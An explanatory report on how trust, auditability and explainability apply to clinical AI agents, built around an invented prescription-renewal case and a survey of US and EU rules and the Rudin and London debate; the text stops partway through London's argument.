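# Trustworthiness by design in high-stakes AI agents: auditability, explainability and interpretable reasoning

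## What it means for an AI agent to be trustworthy, auditable and explainable

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting on what it finds, with little or no human input between steps. In medicine, developers have built agents that search patient records, check drug combinations and draft orders, and a few agents now take steps that used to require a licensed professional. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah officials have waived the rules that kept AI from handling prescriptions. The state now allows supervised pilots in which one company's agent renews existing prescriptions and another's writes first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

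Patients, clinicians and regulators need good reasons to rely on a high-stakes AI agent. The usual terms for these reasons are trustworthy, transparent, auditable and explainable. Their meanings overlap in everyday speech, but a system can have one of these properties without the others.

### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets it answer questions and follow instructions. Many of these models write out steps before answering, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

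A language model only produces text, and the surrounding software makes it an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a plan or a next step. If the step calls for a tool, such as a database query, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses the result to choose its next step, which may be another query, a question to the patient or a final action. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, hits a limit set by the developers, or hands the case to a human professional (escalation). *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) maps 557 studies of medical agents and describes further parts that many systems add: memory across steps, retrieval of guidelines or literature, revision after an error, and several agents with separate roles.

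*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, reports substantial disagreement over what "agentic AI" means in healthcare. One participant joked that agents were supposed to do in 2025 whatever language models could not do in 2024, and that "agentic systems" would do in 2026 whatever agents could not.

### From advice to action

Older clinical software mostly produces risk scores or warnings for a clinician to act on, so a person can catch a bad output before it affects the patient. An agent that acts itself reduces or removes that check. It also creates more opportunities for error. For example, an agent may plan correctly and then send a malformed query to the records system. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, conclude that evaluators must now examine the whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions,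 rather than one model and its output.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models into levels by what each may do, and each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it. At L0 the system only informs. It can explain what an MRI scan is but gives no personal advice. At L1 it extracts and combines information, such as the list of medicines in a discharge note. At L2 it supports decisions by recommending whether a particular patient should have an MRI, and a clinician turns the recommendation into an order or ignores it. At L3 the system is a supervised agent that gathers earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for a clinician to review and sign.

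A renewal agent that sends every request to a physician for approval is at L3. The same software acting without that approval would be beyond the top of the scale, although Ye and colleagues expect that agents will eventually execute low-risk steps alone under explicit policies and access controls. An agent's autonomy therefore depends partly on what people permit it to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs on tests. So far, people have granted agents only narrow permissions. The interview study found no fully autonomous systems in clinical settings, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which has its own three-level scale, places no current system fully at the top level.

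### One patient and four questions

Ruth Keller, an invented patient, is 67 and takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Her dose is 20 milligrams a day, within the usual range on the label in RemedyRepack's *LISINOPRIL tablets, for oral use* (2026). Her tablets run out on Friday, so she opens a renewal service on her phone. The agent behind it works through four steps:

1. It checks her identity by comparing a photo of her driving licence with her account.
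2. It queries a pharmacy database, which returns her physician's prescription, two years of fills at the same dose, and a last fill of 90 tablets 87 days ago.
3. It asks about side effects and other drugs. Headache, dizziness and cough are the common complaints in the *Prinivil Prescribing Information*, the label for a brand of lisinopril. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen matter too, because in elderly patients the combination can harm the kidneys, according to the label text in DrugCentral, a drug database.
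4. It renews the prescription or escalates to a physician.

Ruth answers no to every question. The agent sends a 90-day renewal to her pharmacy, and a message on her screen gives the reason: her dose is stable, and she reports no side effects or interacting drugs. If she had mentioned ibuprofen for her knee, the case would have gone to a physician.

Ten days earlier, a blood test at her doctor's office showed that her kidney function had dropped. The pharmacy database holds no laboratory results, so the agent did not have this one.

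*What happened?* is a question of fact that stored evidence can settle. Records can show which database the agent queried, what came back, how Ruth answered and what went to the pharmacy, even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

*Why did it happen?* This question is about what caused the decision. The message on Ruth's screen gives an explanation that could be wrong, even if it looks sensible. If the agent would have renewed the prescription even if she had reported dizziness, then her lack of side effects did not drive the decision.

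Judging whether the agent was right requires a standard from outside the system. The agent acted correctly by its own rules, but a physician who had seen the blood test might have wanted another test or a different dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes this gap by calling a full health record "a clinical narrative" and pharmacy data "a fill record". The office also points out that pharmacists in most US states may already extend some prescriptions on dispensing history alone when they cannot reach the prescriber. Whether the agent did well therefore depends partly on whether one compares it with an ideal physician or with ordinary practice.

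The company, the supervising physician and the doctor who first prescribed the drug could each be responsible for what the agent does. Even a perfect log would not settle which of them is, because people assign responsibility through contracts, licences and law. Companies may try to avoid responsibility. The Utah office found that one operator's terms of service included a claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and proposed striking the clause.

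Official frameworks make similar distinctions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency NIST, associates transparency with "what happened", explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why". It treats correctness separately, under validity and reliability, and cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), distinguishes between explaining the data behind a decision, its rationale and who is responsible.

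### Trust and trustworthiness

An agent is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a given task. Trust is the attitude of the person relying on it, in this case Ruth. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) ties both to a "contract", a stated expectation about what the system will do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she sees no risk, she is using the system without trusting it. The contract has to be explicit because trusting a system to keep one contract does not mean trusting it to keep another. Ruth may trust the agent to renew the right drug and still doubt that it will keep her data private.

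People can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, then measuring their trust again. Suppose the operator's check for drug interactions breaks overnight. If Ruth trusts the agent because the screen looks professional, she will keep trusting it after the fault. Her trust was unwarranted even while the check worked and she came to no harm. If she instead relies on error rates that an independent body keeps up to date, her trust should fall once those rates reflect the fault.

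In this account, warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. It is intrinsic when the person understands the system's true reasoning and finds that it matches her idea of good reasoning. It is extrinsic when it comes from a track record, a well-chosen test or an expert's judgement. People trust doctors in both ways, for the evidence they cite and for their history of correct diagnoses.

### Records and explanations

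The remaining terms concern what people can learn about the agent.

| Term | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs | Ruth can see that software handled her request and which database it used |
| Auditability | Someone other than the operator can establish afterwards what the system did, on what data, under which version and with whose approval | A state inspector can reconstruct the query, Ruth's answers and the renewal |
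| Explainability | The capacity of a system to give a person understandable reasons for one output or for its general behaviour | Ruth can find out why she got 90 more days of tablets |
| Interpretable model | A model simple enough in form that a person can read how its inputs produce its output | One page of rules: escalate for any listed side effect or interacting drug, otherwise renew |
| Post-hoc explanation | An account that a separate method produces after the decision, without having shaped it | A second program writes Ruth's message once the renewal has gone out |
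| Faithfulness | The degree to which an explanation reports what actually drove the output | The message cites her answers, and her answers did determine the result |
| Plausibility | The degree to which an explanation convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful | Ruth finds the message sensible and takes the tablets |

Interpretable models are older than language models. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on antibiotics, drew its conclusions from explicit rules and could display them. Fan and colleagues call the reasoning of such systems transparent but brittle, since people had to write and maintain all the knowledge by hand. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat the label "interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights the words in a neural network's input. Researchers had taken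 the weights as a readable account of the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on that.

Jacovi and Goldberg's main concern is that researchers confuse an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, with its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, since the judge will act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, so they can't establish faithfulness. Better decisions by users don't establish it either. In a thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better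 decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that perfect faithfulness will never be found, and ask for degrees of it that are sufficient for a given use.

A reasoning trace is faithful if its written steps capture the model's internal decision process. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from another property also called faithfulness, which is whether an output sticks to what the user supplied. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models. For that reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

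An agent can be auditable without being explainable, or explainable without being auditable. Suppose the operator stores every query, answer, model version and approval, but the decision to renew comes from a large neural network that nobody can interpret. An inspector could replay Ruth's case step by step and still not know why the network produced that decision. Now suppose the operator uses the one-page list of rules instead and shows Ruth exactly which rule applied, but stores nothing. Ruth has a good explanation, but six months later no outsider can establish what the database returned or whether those rules were in force when the decision was made.

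### Three audiences

Ruth has to decide whether to take the tablets, whether to use the service again, and whether to tell a doctor something the agent did not ask about. A full account of the model's reasoning would not help her much. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues observe that a layperson gains no intrinsic trust from even a very simple model if she has no prior idea of what good reasoning for the task looks like. Ruth can use a plain reason, a statement of what the agent did not check (here, her blood tests) and a way to reach a person. For the rest, she depends on experts who have examined the system.

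A clinician who supervises the agent has to decide whether to approve, change or reject this renewal, often with many more waiting. The clinician needs the facts of the case and any reasons the agent might be wrong about it. Because the clinician has expectations about good reasoning, a faithful account of the agent's grounds could expose a mistake. If the account is merely plausible, it could hide the mistake and encourage over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong.

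The regulator decides whether the agent may operate at all, for which drugs and under what supervision. Ruth's case is one of thousands, so the regulator needs rates of error and escalation, comparisons between groups of patients, and records it can use to check the operator's own figures. The ICO's guidance makes a related distinction between outcome-based explanations, which cover a particular decision, and process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governs its system. Ruth's message is outcome-based. It gives the regulator almost nothing to check, and Ruth would probably not read a version long enough to satisfy the regulator.

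### Why design decides

Developers determine most of these properties when they build the system, because records it doesn't keep can't be recovered later. Suppose Ruth's kidneys fail in the spring and an inspector opens her case. If the developers did not store the database's original response, a new query will return a history that includes later prescription fills. If they did not record the model version, a rerun may test a different model. If they discarded the reasoning trace, they can still ask the model why it renewed the prescription, but the reply will be a post-hoc explanation generated months after the decision.

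The same holds for choices other than storage, such as whether to use a readable list of rules or a neural network, which tools the agent may call, and under what conditions it escalates. Developers can revise these choices later, but the changes will affect only future patients.

Ye and colleagues note that agents built from several tools and services often lack a continuous record from one step to the next, which makes a failure or near miss difficult to reconstruct. Research habits may be part of the reason, since most of the studies that Fan and colleagues reviewed emphasise accuracy and similar scores, and check less consistently whether anyone could trace the evidence behind an answer.

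## What laws and official guidance require

The United States has no federal regulation specifically for clinical AI agents. Industry groups have been issuing their own guidance instead, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. The company behind Ruth's renewal would have to work out its duties from laws on medical devices, health privacy, records software and insurance. The European Union has a general AI law, but its main requirements for medical devices do not apply until August 2028.

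Most of these laws and guidance documents require someone to keep records, provide information about a system, or let a person review its output. Fewer give people a right to the reasons for decisions about them. The most demanding of these rights come from data protection and consumer credit law, and even they only require an explanation of which facts about a person affected the decision and how.

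### Software whose basis a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device covers software intended for diagnosis or treatment. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. The exemption, at 21 U.S.C. 360j(o)(1)(E), has four criteria, and software must meet all of them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads each one:

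1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern from a sensor such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

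Criterion 4 is a condition for avoiding device regulation, not a legal duty to build explainable software. A developer who cannot meet it may still sell the product as a device, which generally means satisfying FDA that it is safe and effective.

FDA revised its guidance twice in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) covers the version of 6 January, which replaced guidance from 2022, and the agency issued a further version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers can choose another approach that satisfies the statute. To meet criterion 4, FDA recommends that they:

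- state the intended use, users and patients;
- identify the input data, how to obtain them and what quality they need;
- describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
- show relevant facts about the particular patient, including missing or unexpected data.

A developer can write the first three once for the whole system. The fourth is specific to each case and has to reach the clinician before she decides. It would help a physician reviewing Ruth's renewal the most, because it could show her that the agent had seen no recent kidney test.

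The "basis" that a clinician reviews is mostly medical evidence. FDA's examples include software that applies practice guidelines to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. A specialist can check the list against the guidelines and the patient's results without knowing how the software computed it. FDA applies the same recommendations to complex and proprietary software. It accepts a summary of the method, at a level of detail suited to the user, that simply names machine learning techniques.

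FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, for instance how her data matched the criteria in a guideline. In a system of explicit rules, that display can be a faithful account of the decision, but a language model could produce the same display after reaching its answer in some other way. FDA's recommendations for criterion 4 include no test to distinguish the two cases, so software could satisfy them with a plausible, medically sound explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

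FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician must decide, language that is new in 2026 according to National Law Review. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on automated systems, which it says includes missing a problem because no alert appeared. The bias grows when a clinician is in a hurry. Software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk can therefore fall outside device regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

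An agent that renews Ruth's prescription without a clinician fails criterion 3, because it makes no recommendation to a professional, and criterion 4, because no professional reviews anything before the tablets are dispensed. If it gives advice to Ruth, FDA treats that function as a device too. A better explanation on her screen would not qualify the agent for the exemption, which depends on a professional receiving the explanation. Utah's waiver would not exempt it from FDA's rules either, because the waiver lifts only state rules.

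Sending every request to a physician would bring the agent closer to the exemption. Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a single recommendation where a list of options would normally be expected no longer faces enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The physician would still need enough time and information to disagree, and whether clinicians can do this in practice needs to be tested experimentally.

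The exemption relies on something close to intrinsic trust, because the clinician personally judges the grounds. Device regulation supports extrinsic trust, which is the only kind available for an agent that acts alone.

### Activity logs and facts about models

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, comes closest to imposing a general auditability duty. Its Security Rule, at 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires health care providers, insurers and their contractors to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. The duty applies continuously to the whole system, and the Department of Health and Human Services enforces it.

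These audit controls are meant for security, so a hospital should be able to find out which employee opened a celebrity's chart. The rule lists no AI-specific events, so a log might record that the agent's account queried Ruth's fill history at 9:14 but omit the model version, the data returned and the grounds for renewal. An investigator could use that log to rule out a data breach but not to reconstruct the decision.

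Ruth has no right to the security log under this provision. HIPAA separately lets patients see records that a provider used to make decisions about them, which would plausibly cover her fill history. Whether it would cover a stored reasoning trace is less clear. HIPAA also applies to a provider only if it conducts certain standard transactions electronically, such as insurance claims. A renewal service that takes payment only from patients could fall outside the law unless it works for a provider or insurer that is covered by it.

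A second federal rule, HTI-1, applies to companies that develop certified electronic health record software. Since January 2025, those that supply a predictive tool as part of this software have had to give users a structured set of "source attributes" about the model. According to *Clinical Domain*, a textbook chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, these include the training data, performance, known limitations and the populations used for validation, and clinicians must be able to access them within their normal workflow.

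These facts are available before any decision and are the same for every patient. A physician might learn from them that the developers had tested the model mostly on people under 65, which would be useful in Ruth's case. They would not explain why the model renewed her tablets. HTI-1 also does not cover an agent that an independent company runs outside the certified software.

In December 2025 the federal health-IT office proposed removing the disclosure requirements as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal does not itself lift the requirements, and *Clinical Domain*, which describes the rules as of 2026, still treats the disclosures as mandatory. If a final rule removes them, hospitals that want the same information will have to get it through their contracts with vendors.

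### Refusals of insurance coverage

Insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore whether they will pay for it. US law gives individual cases more protection in this area, mainly by allowing only people to refuse coverage.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. *Clinical Domain* summarises the federal position as a ban on using AI output as the sole basis for a denial. The underlying regulation, at 42 CFR 422.566(d), requires a physician or another suitable professional to review a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it. Software can still draft the denial for a physician to sign. A separate provision requires the plan to give the patient specific written reasons for the denial.

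Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 815. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the law bars insurers and their agents from using an algorithm or AI system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The scope of the ban depends on how "partly" is read. On a broad reading, a reviewer who gives any weight to a model's recommendation to refuse coverage would break the law. A narrower reading would bar software from deciding any part of the refusal but let the reviewer consult it.

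The Texas law also lets the state's insurance department audit how insurers use such systems. Without that power, the ban would be hard to enforce, because a denial letter looks the same whether its signer reviewed the case carefully or quickly agreed with the software. An auditor needs to know what the software showed the reviewer and what the reviewer did next. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, similarly reserves medical-necessity denials for licensed professionals and opens the software to state inspection.

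All three sets of rules guard against wrongful refusals. Insurers can still automate approvals, which makes sense when the main danger is that patients go without treatment. With a renewal agent, the main danger can be a wrongful approval. Perhaps the agent should have refused or escalated Ruth's request, and a law modelled on Texas's would not have protected her.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In Ruth's case the same company might be both.

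Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes on sale and during use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article specifies minimum log entries, including the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. It gives no such list for medicine. Companion provisions require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, but slow kidney damage might be detected only after six months.

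Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks, performance for particular groups and the measures for human oversight. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, a qualification that allows for systems with little such ability. Nearly all of this information describes the system and reaches the deployer before use.

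Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it operates. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system. Oversight must suit the system's risk and autonomy, but the article does not require a person to approve every output. An agent that acts alone while a physician monitors its decisions might comply if she can intervene effectively. If the agent sends a message that reaches the pharmacy in seconds, she would need some way to recall it.

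The Act's timetable changed shortly before these duties were due to start. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk obligations, which include Articles 12 to 14:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, as National Law Review notes;
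- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices.

Most AI medical devices belong to the later group. According to Taylor Wessing, an AI device is high-risk if EU device law covers it and requires an outside body to assess it, and the vast majority of AI-enabled devices need such an assessment. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs one, so a European version of Ruth's agent would probably be high-risk. MedTech Europe notes that the Omnibus made no separate arrangement for medical technology, so the manufacturer would have to comply with the AI Act and device law in parallel.

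A different proposal, which the European Commission published in December 2025 to revise device law, could change that. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* identifies it as COM(2025) 1023. According to Osborne Clarke, it would move medical devices to another part of the Act's annexes, and the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Logging, information and oversight duties for medical AI would then depend on what legislators wrote into device law.

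Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer's decision based on the output of a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

This right covers only systems listed in Annex III. An ordinary medical device is classified as high-risk under a different provision, so patients have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of its decisions. Annex III does include some systems related to medicine, such as those that triage emergency patients, set health insurance prices or help public authorities decide who is eligible for health services. A European could therefore have a statutory right to an explanation if a system raised her health insurance premium, but not if one renewed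 her prescription for blood pressure tablets.

Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed chapter. Until December 2027, a deployer can therefore argue that there are no high-risk Annex III systems that the right in Article 86 applies to.

### Rights to reasons

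European patients and consumers have an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force. Article 15(1)(h) requires the organisation that controls a person's data to give her, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about her. She can ask after the decision has been made.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in February 2025, in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as too low. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result. The dispute over whether its answer was adequate went through several Austrian bodies before a Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

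The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand the decision from either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency objected that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to the authority or court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

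In Ruth's case, such an answer might be that the agent would have escalated her request if she had reported using ibuprofen. This reveals little about the model's internal workings, but someone can test it by changing that input and running the agent again.

The right to an explanation is secure only for decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect the person. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that calculating a score can count as such a decision when another company draws heavily on it. A token human signature may therefore not remove the right, but a physician's real review probably would. Adding a clinician brings an agent closer to the American exemption but can weaken the patient's claim to an explanation in Europe.

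US credit law is stricter about giving reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It normally has 30 days from receiving the completed application to do so. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score or that its internal policy ruled her out.

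The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If a scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of her car, the lender has to say so, even if she cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. In the terms used here, the law requires the explanation to be faithful, even if that makes it less plausible.

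The commentary also describes how to find the principal reasons in a system that awards points for each factor. A lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The factors where she fell furthest short are the reasons. In this invented case, the two methods rank her reasons differently:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
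|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 5 | 15 | 10 | 22 | 17 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 25 | 13 | 27 | 15 |

Existing debt ranks first under one method and credit history under the other, and the commentary accepts both methods. So even with a fully readable model, "the principal reason" depends on which comparison the lender chooses. The calculation also assumes that each factor contributes its own points. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so a lender needs another method to estimate each factor's contribution, and the accuracy of its notices depends on that method.

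Credit law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the principal reasons, which helps her correct a mistake or improve her chances next time. No equivalent rule requires a medical agent to give Ruth the principal reasons for renewing her tablets. Unlike a refused applicant, a patient harmed by an approval may not know that she has anything to ask about.

### The American Medical Association's framework

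The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, published a governance framework for clinical agents in October 2026. It has no legal force, but regulators, hospitals and courts may draw on it when deciding what counts as careful practice. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, describes the framework's four questions as guides to liability and licensure. According to Vaidya, they cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. The framework's principle is that an agent needs evidence to support it before it takes on a clinical function and must keep performing well afterwards.

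These questions are about permission and responsibility, and a hospital could settle them without knowing how a model reasons. For an agent that renews prescriptions, it might permit stable doses of listed drugs, exclude patients with kidney disease and name the physician who is responsible for errors. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA followed up at the end of the month with a more detailed framework on how the parties should share responsibility for decisions, actions and failures.

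The October framework is somewhat at odds with policies that the association's delegates had adopted in June, in which the AMA described AI as an assistive tool and rejected the idea of an autonomous decision-maker. One of those policies, as Pierce reports, requires tools to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician, and calls for "transparent, auditable data" on safety and efficacy. The October framework sets conditions for agents that perform clinical functions, which at least prepares for the possibility that some will act with less direction from physicians than the June policy requires.

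The American Medical Association (AMA) asks for explainability mainly as information about medical evidence. AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* says physicians need enough information to make sound decisions, which may include the data sources and how the evidence was graded. This is close to FDA's reading of criterion 4. The AMA also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a refusal, which would give physicians something specific to contest.

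### Who can ask for what

An operator could use a model that nobody can interpret and still meet most of these requirements by keeping good logs, publishing validation results and giving a qualified person the power to intervene. The *Dun and Bradstreet* ruling and the credit rules are harder to satisfy this way because they require statements about what actually determined a result, which an organisation cannot make truthfully unless it knows what those causes were. It does not have to give an account of the network's internal computations.

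| Audience | Source of the duty | Who owes what | System or single case | Before or after the decision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, consumer or applicant | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Data controller explains the procedure and principles applied | Single case | After, on request | In force |
| | AI Act Article 86 | Deployer explains the system's role and the decision's main elements | Single case | After, on request | Annex III systems only; high-risk rules for these start 2 December 2027 |
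| | US credit law | Lender gives specific principal reasons for refusal | Single case | After | In force |
| | Medicare Advantage rules | Insurer provides professional review and specific reasons for denial | Single case | Review before, reasons after | In force |
| | Texas SB 815 | Insurer keeps AI from making denials, even partly | Single case | Before | In force |
| Clinician or hospital | US decision-support exemption | Developer seeking the exemption lets a clinician review the basis | Both | Before | In force; FDA guidance revised January 2026 |
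| | HTI-1 | Developer of certified records software discloses facts about predictive tools | System | Before | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 |
| | AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | Provider supplies instructions and designs for human oversight | Mostly system | Before and during use | Medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| | AMA framework | Sets out questions about tasks, situations and accountability | System | Before and during use | Professional guidance, no legal force |
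| Regulator or auditor | HIPAA audit controls | Provider, insurer or contractor records and examines system activity | System | During and after | In force |
| | AI Act Article 12 | Provider builds in automatic event logs | System, with entries that may help reconstruct cases | During | Medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| | Texas SB 815 | Insurer submits its use of AI to state audit | Both | Any time | In force |

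## Arguments over whether trust needs explanation

The law mostly lets operators use models that nobody can interpret. Computer scientists, doctors and philosophers disagree about whether people can be justified in relying on such models. They wrote the main texts between 2018 and 2023, mostly about software that advises clinicians, and several of their arguments change when an agent acts alone.

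The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. People place trust well when they trust what is trustworthy and withhold trust from what isn't, so they need evidence that helps them tell the difference. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call a similar kind of trust warranted. On this view, an explanation helps Ruth only if it makes her more confident in a sound agent and less confident in a faulty one. The dispute is over whether people can place trust well in a system that nobody can explain.

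### Rudin: use models that people can read

The best-known case for interpretable models comes from the computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. By a black box she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. Her argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first.
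2. If the imitation matched the original everywhere, people could use it and discard the original. An explanation of a model they still need must therefore be wrong somewhere.
3. Nobody can be sure which explanations are the wrong ones, so people cannot rely on them when the stakes are high.
4. For many high-stakes tasks, an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box.

She concludes that developers should build interpretable models for such tasks and stop trying to explain black boxes.

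An imitation can also reproduce a model's predictions while using different facts. Suppose a program predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Race correlates with both in the data Rudin has studied, so a fairly accurate imitation could use race to predict rearrest. A judge who took the imitation as an explanation of the program would wrongly conclude that the program used race.

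Many researchers assume that interpretability costs accuracy. DARPA, a US defence research agency, illustrated the supposed trade-off with a chart that, as Rudin points out, had no data behind it and no units on its axes. Her counterexample is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts rearrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising this sum:

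share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, CORELS includes another rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake is about 73% with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3% with three.

A readable model also helps a supervisor who has information the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A physician who saw Ruth's renewal rules on one page would notice that none of them mentions kidney function, and could look for a blood test.

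Rudin suggests a legal rule that would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

The main difficulty is that her evidence may not extend to unstructured data, such as a patient's own description of symptoms. She acknowledges that it comes mostly from structured data, such as tables with columns for age and number of arrests. She accepts that deep neural networks have large advantages on images, though she reports that developers can build some interpretability into those networks too.

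Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong in some cases also supports a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. Clinicians use laboratory tests with known error rates every day. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking for enough faithfulness for a given use, which would treat explanations the same way. But someone would then have to measure how often the explanations are unfaithful, and Rudin's objection still holds wherever this hasn't been measured.

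### London: accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics of black boxes hold software to a standard that medicine itself does not meet:

1. Doctors reasonably use treatments that work without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium's effect on mood remains uncertain.
2. Patients have suffered when doctors trusted an explanation more than a test. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more breast tissue would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory to be false.
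3. A less accurate model means more missed diagnoses and more unnecessary tests.

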